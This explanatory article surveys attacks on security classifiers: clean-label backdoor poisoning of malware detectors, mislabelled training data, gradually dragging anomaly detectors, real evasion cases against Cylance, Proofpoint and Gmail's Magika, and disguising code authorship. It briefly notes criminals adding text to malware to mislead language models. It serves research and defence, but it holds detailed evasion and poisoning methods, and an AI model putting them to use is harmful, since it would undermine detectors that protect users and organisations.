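A vendor needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to train a malware classifier. Harmless programs are especially hard to cover because there are so many custom tools, old versions and compilers. In *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) describe how vendors fill the gap with shared feeds such as VirusTotal, where anyone can upload files, and use antivirus engines' verdicts as labels. Other files come from customers' computers and from honeypots, decoy systems set up to be attacked. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) point out that an attacker who can't access a vendor's existing training data can still add to it through such channels.

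This arrangement lets an attacker choose some of the files but not their labels. An attack can work even if every label is correct.

### Backdoors with correct labels

In a *clean-label backdoor*, the attacker adds the same combination of features (the trigger) to many harmless programs and uploads them. Antivirus engines correctly label the programs benign, and a classifier trained on them learns to treat the trigger as a sign of harmless software. The attacker can then add the trigger to malware to get it classified as benign. An ordinary accuracy test doesn't reveal the backdoor, because the classifier's verdicts on files without the trigger don't change.

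Severi and colleagues chose their triggers with SHAP, a method that divides a model's score among the features of a file:

$$\text{score}=\phi_0+\sum_j\phi_j$$

Here $\phi_0$ is a baseline and $\phi_j$ is the contribution of feature $j$, which is negative if the feature makes the file look benign. Adding up each feature's contributions over many files shows which features influence the model most.

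One kind of trigger sets influential features to values that are rare or only weakly related to whether a file is malicious. Little of the other training data then contradicts the link the attacker wants the model to learn, but the poisoned files look unusual. A stealthier kind uses a combination of feature values already found in hundreds or thousands of real harmless programs, so the poisoned files resemble ordinary ones.

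The researchers tested both kinds on the original EMBER data, with 600,000 training files. When they could set any feature freely and poisoned 1% of the files with an eight-feature trigger, the tree model detected less than 3% of the malware it had previously caught. With 0.25% poisoned, it still missed more than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. Small triggers worked less well on a neural network, but a 32-feature trigger reduced its detection to about 5%.

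A real attacker can't set most of these features. The EMBER extractor hashes strings, imports and similar data into fixed-length lists, and working backwards from a list to a file is extremely difficult. An attacker can directly edit only 35 of the 2,351 features, and only 17 of those independently of one another. The table shows how the tree model performed against triggers limited to these 17 features, with 6,000 poisoned files, before and after the best of three defences.

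| Trigger | Malware detected after the attack | Detected after the defence | Poisoned files removed | Harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare values | 59% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,184 |
| Values that say little either way | 56% | 99% | 6,000 | 11,480 |
| Combination common in harmless files | 83% | 84% | 204 | 8,927 |

The defence, an isolation forest, removes files that are unusually easy to separate from the rest. It found every poisoned file with an unusual trigger and almost none with a stealthy one. The stealthy trigger was less effective, however, and only 17% of the malware carrying it evaded the classifier. The defence worked only when the researchers restricted it to the 32 most important features. On the full set, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

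The other two defences looked for groups of suspiciously similar files. Against the stealthy trigger, one of them removed 1,607 poisoned files but also 115,282 harmless ones, more than a third of the total.

Severi and colleagues also added the triggers to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran them in a sandbox. All the harmless programs that accepted the trigger kept their benign label. Of the malicious programs that accepted it, 61–66% still behaved maliciously. Many others couldn't take the trigger, usually because they were already larger than the file size it required. Overall, an attacker could use at most 47% of the malware, although someone writing new malware could design it around the trigger.

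An attacker may also find it harder to poison the same share of a larger training set. One percent is 6,000 files in EMBER's training set but a million in a vendor's collection of 100 million. The experiments don't show whether an attack on such a large collection needs the same share.

### Protecting only the attacker's own malware

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned in *Jigsaw Puzzle* that malware authors have little interest in protecting anyone else's malware. The researchers therefore designed a backdoor whose trigger works only for one malware family. A trigger that works for any malware changes the model more than the attacker needs.

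They searched for a trigger $m$ that makes the target family $T$ look benign, leaves other malware $R$ looking malicious, and leaves benign apps $B$ looking benign:

$$\min_m\;\lambda_1\ell(T{+}m,\text{benign})+\lambda_2\ell(R{+}m,\text{malicious})+\lambda_3\ell(B{+}m,\text{benign})+\lambda_4\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Each $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from the verdict the attacker wants. The last term keeps the trigger small, and the $\lambda$ values set how much each term counts. The trigger and the poisoned model depend on each other, so the search alternates between improving the trigger and retraining a local copy of the model.

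The test used about 150,000 Android apps from 2015 and 2016. The attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training set, or about 100 apps. For ten malware families, 74% to 98% of the previously caught samples escaped detection once they carried the trigger. The same trigger helped 9% to 66% of other malware escape, so it was more selective for some families than for others. The F1 score on ordinary apps stayed between 0.923 and 0.928, compared with 0.926 for a clean model.

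These figures are for an attacker who had the whole training set and knew the model's design. When the attacker had only a tenth of the data, the success rate in three families ranged from 49% to 95%.

Yang and colleagues tested four defences, two of which had worked at least moderately well against an ordinary backdoor. STRIP mixes a suspicious file's features with those of other files and checks whether the verdict stays unusually stable. MNTD trains thousands of models, half of them with random backdoors, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the table, a score of 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

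| Backdoor | STRIP | MNTD |
|---|---|---|
| Protects any malware | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Protects only the Mobisec family | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Protects only Leadbolt | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Protects only Tencentprotect | 0.47 | 0.53 |

MNTD also scored 0.92 against Severi and colleagues' stealthy trigger, so it can find a backdoor that filtering the training data misses. A defender could check one family at a time for a selective backdoor, but Yang and colleagues note that the attacker could split the family into smaller groups, each with its own trigger.

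When they limited the trigger to features they could produce with real code, 79–93% of the malware in three families escaped detection, and MNTD still did no better than guessing at whether a classifier had a backdoor. They built on the 2020 transplantation software. Apps made with that software often failed when Scano and colleagues re-tested it, so fewer working malicious apps might escape than these figures suggest.

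More recent work has looked at which harmless files to poison. According to *RAMP* (2026), earlier studies found that backdoors work better if the poisoned files resemble malware or are hard for the model to learn.

Adding more poisoned files doesn't always help the attacker. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) tested classifiers paired with a drift detector, which flags files unlike the training data, and found that more poisoned files made the attack less successful in some set-ups. These drift detectors compress each file's features and try to reconstruct them, which requires keeping the poisoned files distinguishable from one another. As the number of poisoned files grew, they no longer all fit near the centre of the benign data, so the detectors placed files with the trigger further out, where they looked unusual.

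### Copied and mistaken labels

An attacker who can cause wrong labels doesn't need such a carefully designed trigger. In 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky reported harmless files as malicious on VirusTotal to test whether competitors copied its verdicts. Other companies' products then flagged the files too. If products copy one another, requiring several to agree protects less than it seems to, because their verdicts may all come from one mistake. Joyce and colleagues reduced this risk by counting only unrelated products when they labelled EMBER2024.

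Labels can also be wrong because malware has fooled the engines that assign them. A sample that evades detection this way then poisons the vendor's next round of training. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, measured how much damage this could do.

Researchers used five published attack tools to alter real Windows malware, and kept the most evasive version of each program. This produced one set of 44,347 samples labelled by malware family and another of 33,596 labelled by type, such as spyware. The 2018 EMBER classifier detected only 42% of the first set's originals. Of the originals it did detect, 98.4% in the first set and 92.2% in the second had an altered version that evaded it. The researchers didn't check whether the altered programs still worked.

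They then trained classifiers on data that included altered malware, varying how much they added and what share of it was mislabelled as benign. When they added none, 26.1% of the family set's held-out altered malware escaped detection. When altered malware made up 0.5% of the training data and all of it was labelled benign, 92.8% escaped. The F1 score on the ordinary test set was 0.996 in both cases. That test set contained no altered malware, so it couldn't reveal the problem.

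The jump may be unusually large. The family-trained classifier was trained on a narrow collection of similar programs, and it detected only 27.5% of the malware in the other dataset. The type-trained classifier did much worse to begin with, missing 72.9% of altered malware, and wrong labels raised that share further. The training and test samples also came from the same attack tools, which probably made it easier for the classifiers to learn to treat those tools' traces as signs of benign software.

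The remedy is to correct the labels, though not all of them have to be right. When at most 10% of the added samples were mislabeled, adding them generally improved detection of altered malware, because the correctly labeled samples worked as adversarial training. On the family set, adding them made detection worse once 20% were mislabeled. A vendor can therefore gain a lot by waiting before it trusts a "benign" verdict, as Joyce and colleagues did, although the classifier then learns about new software later.

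### Dragging an anomaly detector

Anomaly detectors that keep learning from new traffic can be poisoned without any labels. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) warned that continuous retraining lets an attacker shape the model gradually, which may be hard to notice.

We can calculate how many points this takes for a simple detector. Suppose the detector represents each network request as a point, computes the average of $n_0$ normal points, and accepts anything within a distance $r$ of that centre. It then includes each accepted point in the average. An attacker whose intrusion lies beyond that distance can send harmless requests that fall just within it to pull the centre towards the intrusion.

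The best place for each request is exactly $r$ from the current centre, in the direction of the intrusion. If the detector keeps its whole history, the attacker's $k$-th request makes up one part in $n_0+k$ of the new average, so it moves the centre by $r/(n_0+k)$. After $m$ requests the centre has moved by

$$r\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n_0+k}\approx r\ln\left(1+\frac{m}{n_0}\right)$$

Each request moves the centre less than the one before, because the history keeps growing. To move the centre by a distance $d$, the attacker needs about

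$$m\approx n_0\left(e^{d/r}-1\right)$$

requests. With $n_0=1{,}000$ and a shift of $3r$, that is about 19,000. The logarithm slightly overstates the movement, so the true number is a little higher. Nelson and Joseph found this exponential growth in 2006, and it seemed to make the detector quite safe.

The catch is that a detector with an ever-growing history also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate change. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, therefore studied detectors that keep a fixed number of points and discard an old one for each new one. If the discarded point is a random one, each attack request moves the centre by $r/n_0$ on average, however many came before, and the total is

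$$r\,\frac{m}{n_0}$$

The same shift of $3r$ now takes only 3,000 requests. Discarding the old point nearest to the new one helps when the data has few dimensions, but in simulations the protection largely disappeared at 100 dimensions.

Real intrusions can be much closer than $3r$. Kloft and Laskov tested 20 kinds of web attack against 2,950 normal requests to a research institute's server. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 times $r$ outside the boundary. At 0.18, the formulas give the number of requests an attacker needs as 180 with a fixed window of 1,000 and about 197 with a full history, so keeping the full history adds little protection against these attacks. In practice, the attacker had to replace up to 35% of the stored points, because it was hard to build real requests that matched the ideal points.

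Limiting the attacker's share of the traffic works better. If a fraction $\nu$ of new points comes from the attacker, those points push the centre outwards by $r/n_0$ each, while normal points pull it back by an average of $d/n_0$, where $d$ is how far it has already moved. The two effects balance when $\nu r=(1-\nu)d$, so the expected shift can never exceed

$$d_{\max}=r\,\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$$

An attacker who controls 10% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about $0.11r$ on average, even with unlimited time. A shift of $3r$ would take 75% of the traffic. For the 20 web attacks, the minimum share of traffic the attacker needed ranged from 5.5% to 15.2%. In a simulation of the attack that needed 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

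An outsider would struggle to supply 5–15% of the requests to a busy website, but could easily do so on a quiet one. The limit assumes that normal traffic stays centred in the same place. If normal traffic drifts towards the intrusion, the attacker needs a smaller share of the requests.

Moving the centre also leaves some normal requests outside the boundary, causing false alarms that defenders can use to detect the attack. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analysed a protection based on limiting the false positive rate. Barreno and colleagues suggested testing each retrained model on known intrusions and similar variants, which could expose a detector dragged towards one of those intrusions. This test wouldn't expose a backdoor, because the test files don't contain the trigger.

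### Poisoning a network's picture of normal traffic

In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a detector that monitors a whole network for events such as denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few patterns that explain most of the variation in traffic between links, and raises an alarm when traffic doesn't fit them.

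An attacker planning a flood can send varying amounts of junk traffic along the same route beforehand. PCA gives a lot of weight to large variations, so it learns to treat swings on that route as normal. In the group's early tests on Abilene, a research network with 12 main nodes, the detector normally missed 4% of attacks. Adding an average of 4% more traffic to the links on the route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. This attacker could see how much traffic was entering the route and sent more junk when the route was busy.

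An attacker can use much less junk traffic by starting with a little and increasing it each week. Researchers have called this a "boiling frog" attack. Each retrained model accepts slightly stranger traffic than the last, so comparing a new model only with its predecessor may not reveal the trend.

Their defence replaces PCA with a method that is less sensitive to extreme measurements. It resisted the poisoning and had a much lower false positive rate than PCA on poisoned data. It is more direct than filtering because the defender doesn't have to identify the junk traffic.

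### Has anyone poisoned a real detector?

The clearest evidence of deliberate poisoning is still from Gmail, where spammers mass-reported spam as "not spam", although Google didn't reveal how much damage this did.

The evidence on malware detectors is weaker. In 2015, Reuters reported that two former Kaspersky employees had accused the company of secretly doctoring files to make rivals' products block legitimate software. Kaspersky denied the accusation. The company's 2010 experiment makes the method plausible but doesn't show that Kaspersky later used it to cause harm.

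MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a case in which someone uploaded many mutated versions of one ransomware program to VirusTotal. Some couldn't run, but scanners still assigned them to the same ransomware family. Such uploads could fill training data with useless samples, but the uploader may equally have been testing a mutation tool.

None of these cases involved a clean-label backdoor. A well-made one wouldn't change a vendor's usual accuracy figures, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove that nobody has tried. But attackers have a good reason to prefer evasion, because they can test an altered program against a copy of the product the same day. To use a backdoor, they have to plant files long before they need the result and hope that the vendor trains on enough of them.

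## What do real attackers do?

### Testing malware before using it

A malware author can install an antivirus product and test new files against it, but doing this with dozens of products takes a lot of work. VirusTotal scans an uploaded file with dozens of products at once, but it shares uploads with antivirus companies. These companies then have a copy of the program before the attack begins, and can write a signature for it or add it to their next training set. Some malware developers upload early versions anyway, but an author with a finished program has good reason to prefer a scanner that keeps files private.

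Criminals run their own multi-scanner services, known as counter-antivirus services, which promise not to share the files they scan. One was AVCheck, which CyberScoop (2025) describes as large-scale. It let criminals test malware against many antivirus engines without raising alarms, according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*.

Related sites offered "crypting", which the US Justice Department defines as using software to make malware difficult for antivirus programs to detect (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). A criminal can crypt a program, scan it with antivirus engines, and repeat until few or none flag it. This is a black-box attack that requires no knowledge of machine learning. If one crypted version in 20 gets past a product, and the versions succeed or fail independently, a criminal who tries 50 has a 92% chance of finding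 at least one that works.

On 27 May 2025, US authorities seized AVCheck and three related domains, working with Dutch and Finnish police. The seizure was part of Operation Endgame, an international campaign against cybercriminal organisations, according to The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware*. CyberInsider's *Authorities take down malware evasion services used by cybercriminals* reports that Dutch police also set up decoy login pages to identify and warn AVCheck's users.

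### The Cylance bypass

In July 2019, two researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber showed that they could get most malware past Cylance's antivirus product by adding text from a video game. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) explains how they found the weakness. The classifier ran on the customer's own computer, so they had a copy to take apart. A detailed log gave each file's score, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most benign. They also found the function that computed the score and wrote a small program to call it, so they could query it privately and without limit.

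The classifier turned each file into 7,000 features and passed them through a small neural network. Many features depended on which text strings the file contained, and strings are easy to add. The researchers didn't know which strings looked benign, but they found a clue in a short list of exceptions that could override the network's classification. One exception was for a popular online game. They guessed that Cylance had once wrongly flagged the game and then retrained the network to accept it, which might have biased the network towards the game's strings.

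They bought the game, extracted its strings and appended them to a copy of Mimikatz, a hacking tool. Its score rose from −852 to +999. About 60 KB of strings was enough, and the same strings worked on all the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Cylance's product also failed to stop the modified programs they ran on test machines.

The researchers used the spammers' trick of adding innocent words, but on programs instead of emails. They had the whole model and could have computed gradients, but a good guess was quicker. They told SearchSecurity, in *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that the analysis, the bypass and the article took about a week. They didn't warn Cylance before publishing because they didn't consider the bypass a software vulnerability.

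Cylance released a fix three days later. According to the CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the fix made the file-reading software look for signs of tampering, made the model check whether a few features had too much influence, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The bypass had succeeded only 50% of the time in Cylance's own tests, but the CERT Coordination Center pointed out that even this rate meant little effort for an attacker. It also warned that the remaining features almost certainly left room for similar attacks. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the trick still worked on the home edition, but said it had been unable to check the business edition.

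### Scores in Proofpoint's email headers

The email security company Proofpoint exposed its classifier's scores in email headers. Researchers at Silent Break Security trained a copy of the classifier on those scores and used it to learn what kinds of email scored well. They then got malicious emails past the live system, according to PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which lists the case as an exercise, not a criminal attack. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* is the official record of the weakness.

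An attacker can build a surrogate much more easily from a filter's scores than from its verdicts. If the filter scores a message by adding up word weights, subtracting the scores of two messages that differ by one word gives that word's weight.

Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) stressed that the classifier, MLX, was a spam engine that customers commonly used together with another scoring service. That second service helps only if it catches messages written to evade MLX. The response also listed steps customers could take to reduce the risk.

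### Kaspersky attacks its own kind of model

Kaspersky built a neural network similar to the one in its antivirus product, trained it on about 300 million files, half of them malicious, and tried to evade it. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the network detected about 60% of the malware in the test collection.

The simulated attacker could only add new sections and strings to a program, which usually doesn't change its behaviour. With full knowledge of the model, a gradient-based attack hid 89% of the malware the network had detected. Adding strings alone hid 80%, and changing only the statistics of the added sections hid up to 73%. The researchers also looked for a single section that would hide many programs, but their best attempts hid only 25–30%, so they found nothing as convenient as Cylance's game strings.

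The second attacker had no access to the model, as in the common arrangement where the customer's computer extracts a file's features and sends them to the vendor's server for a verdict. An attacker can copy the feature extractor from the customer's software, scan a large collection of files to get labels, and train a surrogate model. The attack transferred about as well as the one with full knowledge, though it needed more steps. Moving the model to a server therefore gave little protection by itself.

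The researchers applied the attack to feature values, with rules to keep them realistic, and didn't report running any altered programs. Several defences failed, including adding random noise to the training data. One method detected half of the altered samples but wrongly flagged about 10% of unaltered ones. Kaspersky argues that fooling one model wouldn't defeat its product, which also uses behavioural detection, written rules and human analysts. This is plausible, but the company didn't report how many of the altered samples the full product would have caught. Kaspersky separately attacked DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious emails, and then added protections, according to a company post copied by Vulners.

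### Looking for gradients in real attacks

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) looked for signs that criminals use the gradient-based methods that dominate research. The team included staff from Meta and the antivirus company Norton. They first searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. Searches for "evasion" and "adversarial machine learning" returned two and six results, and the researchers found no incident that involved gradients. However, a public database is likely to miss successful evasion, because victims often never learn why a detector missed an attack.

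The researchers next examined pages that a commercial phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers, could not classify with confidence. In July 2022, the detector passed 9,174 such pages to human analysts. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that might have been deliberate evasion. The rest were unlike the training data, for example because a brand had a new logo.

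The 100 pages used simple tricks, and some used several. Phishers changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23, cropped images on 20, and left out the company's name on 16. Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading text in pictures.

This is good evidence that simple tricks are common, but weaker evidence that gradient attacks are rare. A very successful attack would have led the detector to classify the page as harmless with high confidence, so the analysts would never have seen it. They also can't tell from a finished page whether its author computed gradients or guessed. In their 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)". elShehaby and Matrawy repeated in 2026 that there was no concrete evidence of gradient-based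 intrusions, but they relied on Apruzzese's work, so this isn't an independent finding.

### Why Facebook's spam detection is hard to query

Apruzzese and colleagues describe why a query-based attack would be difficult on Facebook, where spam has to pass four layers of detection.

| Layer | What it looks for |
|---|---|
| Automation | Scripts and bots |
| Access | Fake or stolen accounts |
| Activity | Unusual behaviour, such as posting very quickly |
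| Application | Forbidden content, such as nudity or hate speech |

Most research on evasion studies the kind of classifier used in the last layer. An attacker who sends it thousands of test images in a short time would probably trigger the first layer. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer blocked them. Facebook may wait, remove the post, ban the account, or ask the user to solve a puzzle. Two identical posts can get different responses, which makes it hard to learn from either.

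A single spam post earns very little, so most spammers have to post a lot, which exposes them to the first three layers. A patient spammer who imitates an ordinary user is harder to catch. Facebook accepts that its activity layer will miss some of these spammers, because few would find the effort worthwhile. This reasoning wouldn't suit a bank or a company with valuable secrets, because one successful attack there can pay for months of preparation.

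### A contest won with 320 queries

CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track* (2021) gives the rules and results of a contest that tested how people evade a detector they can query freely. Contestants had to change the code of ten phishing pages so that seven classifiers gave each page a phishing probability below 0.1, while keeping the pages' appearance in a browser exactly the same. Each success earned one point, and ties went to the team that had used fewer queries.

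| Place | Points out of 70 | Queries | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 320 | Day 42 |
| 2 | 70 | 343 | Day 41 |
| 3 | 70 | 608 | Day 12 |
| 4 | 70 | 9,982 | Day 42 |
| 9 | 3 | 110,222 | Not known |

The winners, a team from Kaspersky, encoded each page so that the classifiers couldn't read it, and added ordinary English prose to make the text look more natural. A script then rebuilt the original page in the browser. The third-place contestant hid the phishing page inside the code of a legitimate website that all seven classifiers accepted. Both methods depended on knowing how browsers work. The contestant in last place made more than 340 times as many queries as the winners and scored three points.

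Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to argue that query counts are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days, whereas the two winners finished on the last of the 42 days. The winners' attack used the fewest queries but may have taken the most time. We can't tell from the dates, because nobody recorded how many hours each team worked. The winners said they started after seeing that the leader had used only 343 queries, which would mean they needed very little time. Apruzzese and colleagues doubt this account, because the winners had made a submission ten days before that score appeared.

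Simple methods also won a malware contest in 2020. The best defence combined signatures, a classifier and a check for attackers who queried it repeatedly. It stopped 77% of the malware contestants submitted, but the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past it and every other detector, mainly by embedding the malware in another program.

### What researchers study and what practitioners worry about

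Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, although many security products use decision trees. Most (63%) used images as test data, and only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Just 20% tested a system in real use.

Many of the papers measured some kind of cost, such as the number of queries or the loss of accuracy, but 27% didn't mention cost. Only three gave a figure in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time, according to the 2023 presentation.

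Surveys have found that many practitioners pay little attention to these attacks. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants didn't know how to respond to such attacks, and their main worry was poisoning. In a 2021 survey, many developers said they had never thought about securing their models. The general response was "Why do so?" when researchers asked hundreds of practitioners about defences in 2022.

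The lack of concern doesn't show that the risk is low, because a developer who has never thought about an attack hasn't judged it unlikely. The surveys also covered machine learning in general, not only security products, whose makers expect attacks.

In a public discussion in 2022, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, argued that finding a change that fools the model takes much less effort than building a tool that produces many varied malicious files with no recognisable pattern. He expected Sophos to block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale. Battista Biggio, a leading researcher in the field, replied that the attacks were still useful for finding weak models. Apruzzese and colleagues think the two were partly talking about different threats, since Sophos worries most about mass attacks and many researchers study subtle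 ones. An attacker who needs to infect only one company might finish before Sophos saw a pattern.

### When gradients were the easy route

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) found that computing gradients was an easy way to attack part of Gmail's malware detection. The attack targeted Magika, a neural network that identifies a file's type. Gmail used it to send attachments to specialised scanners, such as one for PDFs and another for Windows programs. If Magika misidentified a malicious PDF, Gmail might never send it to the PDF scanner. Fooling Magika could therefore be much easier than disguising the malware from a scanner designed to recognise it.

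Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same model, so an attacker could download it and calculate which bytes to change without sending Gmail any test messages. Magika also read only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end, so a small change could have a large effect.

The gradient shortens the search considerably. If an attacker can safely change 500 of those bytes, each to any of 255 other values, there are 127,500 ways to change one byte but about 8 billion ways to change two. The gradient shows which positions are likely to matter, so the attacker tests only the most promising changes. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could also search at random. An attacker with a private copy of the model can run even a slow search without attracting attention, so publishing the model probably helped attackers more than the gradient did.

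The researchers tested seven common file types and changed only bytes that didn't affect how the files worked, such as comments. Changing 13 bytes misled Magika in 90% of cases, and with no limit on the number of changes, the attack always succeeded. In a test that Gmail's team had approved, they sent a malicious PDF between two of their own accounts, and Gmail delivered it.

The 90% refers to misleading Magika, not getting malware through Gmail. In the Gmail test, the researchers chose a PDF that popular antivirus scanners didn't detect. They also had to remove the ".pdf" ending from its name, because Gmail otherwise sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The file still opened normally on one version of Linux, but victims on other systems might have had to restore the ending.

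### How Google fixed Magika

The simplest defence was to retrain Magika and keep the new version secret. Attacks built on one surrogate and limited to ten bytes then succeeded 35% of the time, compared with 90% against the published model. But an attacker could train many surrogates and look for changes that fooled all of them, which made the attack much more successful again. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model read had the same weakness. Adversarial training caused too many mistakes on ordinary files, with accuracy falling from 99% to below 90% when the model was trained against changes of up to 15 bytes.

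Google adopted a fix that scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model processes them. It uses one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. One round leaves enough of a pattern for the model to learn the file types, but a surrogate trained with a different key learns different patterns, so attacks transfer badly to the real model. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file. Even an attacker who trained 512 surrogates and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

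The comparison between 90% and 20% combines two changes, because the first attacker had the exact model and the second didn't. Nasr and colleagues say that an attacker could still succeed by obtaining the model and key or by querying Gmail a very large number of times. The fix removes the advantage that publishing Magika gave attackers, but it doesn't make Magika hard to fool in general.

### Worst-case tests or cost-based threat models?

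A *threat model* states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Many researchers assume the worst case, a white-box attack. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that threat models must also include costs, though they don't object to testing against white-box attacks. A company should first ask whether an attack would be worth carrying out, then how much damage it would do, and only then whether a defence is worth its price.

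If an attack succeeds with probability $p$, earns $V$ when it does, and costs $C$, the attacker's expected profit is

$$pV-C$$

Suppose that blurring logos costs a phisher $50 and works 20% of the time, while a gradient-based attack costs $5,000 and works 90% of the time. The second is more profitable only if

$$0.9V-5{,}000>0.2V-50$$

which means that $V$ must exceed about $7,100. A phisher who expects to earn $1,000 should blur the logo. An attacker who expects to steal $100,000 should pay for the better method.

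The weakness of this approach is that an attack's costs can fall suddenly. If someone turns the gradient-based attack into a tool that costs $100 to use, it becomes the better choice whenever $V$ exceeds about $71. Experts took a week to develop the Cylance bypass, but afterwards anyone could use it by appending the same strings, which Skylight Cyber eventually published. A company that considers only today's costs may have no defence ready when they fall.

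Language models can reduce costs in the same way by writing much of the software that Berlin considered the expensive part of an attack. Most evidence on how criminals evade classifiers dates from 2022 or earlier, so it may understate how much they now automate. Criminals have begun adding text to malware to mislead language models.

Vendors may also spend too little on defence because they don't bear most of the damage. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays a ransom after malware gets past a detector. The vendor may lose almost nothing, because its contract usually protects it from liability, and it could even earn money by helping the customer recover. A cost-based threat model should therefore include the customer's losses as well as the vendor's.

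Worst-case tests are most useful when an attacker can realistically obtain the model, as with Cylance's software and Magika. They are a poor guide to how often attacks will happen, and a vendor that prepares only for gradient-based attacks may miss simpler ones, such as blurring a logo. When a vendor keeps its model on a server, testing with surrogate models and limited queries is more realistic, though Kaspersky's results suggest that an attacker restricted to these methods can be almost as dangerous as one who has the model.

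## Can code and web traffic be disguised from classifiers that trace them?

Some classifiers trace code or web traffic to its source instead of deciding whether it is malicious. Investigators use them to match a program to its author or a piece of compiled code to a known function. Eavesdroppers use them to work out which website someone is visiting over an encrypted connection. Someone evading these classifiers may be a criminal, or a developer or reader with good reason to stay anonymous.

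### How code reveals its author

Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues (2015), in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry*, trained a classifier to recognise programmers by their layout, word choice and syntax. Layout includes whether they indent with tabs or spaces and whether they put an opening brace on its own line. Word choice includes the names and keywords they favour. Syntax habits appear in the program's syntax tree, which records how its parts nest. If a programmer often puts a "return" inside an "if", for example, the tree contains many pairs in which a "return" sits directly below an "if". Reformatting the code or deleting comments doesn't change these pairs. In most cases, the classifier identified programmers about as well from these pairs alone as from all the features together.

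The data came from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everyone solves the same problems, so differences between solutions reflect the programmer more than the task. The classifier identified the correct author 98% of the time among 250 programmers and about 93% among 1,600. It needed only eight training files per person, averaging 70 lines each. Skilled programmers were easier to identify than less skilled ones.

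These tests assumed that the real author was one of the candidates. An investigator with a piece of anonymous malware usually can't be sure of that, and a classifier that has to choose from a list will name someone even if the real author isn't on it.

*When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (2015) extended the method to compiled programs, which are harder to attribute because compilers discard variable names and may rearrange the code. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) tested whether language models can attribute code themselves, and *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) tested whether a classifier can tell which language model wrote a program. Programmers who hide their own habits by letting a model write their code may therefore still reveal which model they used.

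### Imitating another programmer

In *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) automatically rewrote contest solutions by 204 programmers without changing what the programs computed. The edits included turning a "for" loop into an equivalent "while" loop and replacing a C++ output command with the older C version. The inverse feature-mapping problem also applies to this kind of rewriting.

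The attack therefore finds useful edits with Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of edits. The software tries some sequences, queries the classifier for scores, and spends more time on promising branches. It then commits to the best first edit and searches again from there.

The researchers attacked their own versions of two classifiers, both without layout features because any formatting tool can change those.

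| | Random forest by Caliskan-Islam and colleagues | Neural network by Abuhamad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Right author named before the attack | 90% | 88% |
| Right author named after the attack | About 1% | About 1% |
| Successful imitation, with two samples of the other person's code | 77% | 81% |
| Successful imitation, without samples | 71% | 69% |

A random guess among 204 candidates would be right 0.5% of the time, so the attack left the classifiers almost useless. The imitation test covered every pairing of 20 programmers. Most attacks changed ten lines or fewer, in files that averaged 74 lines.

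The rewritten programs still gave the right output on the contest's test data, which for such short programs is reasonable evidence that they still worked correctly. The changes were also hard to spot. Fifteen people who knew that three of their six files had been altered judged 60% of the files correctly. An attacker who couldn't query the classifier and used a surrogate instead still imitated the chosen programmer 52% of the time.

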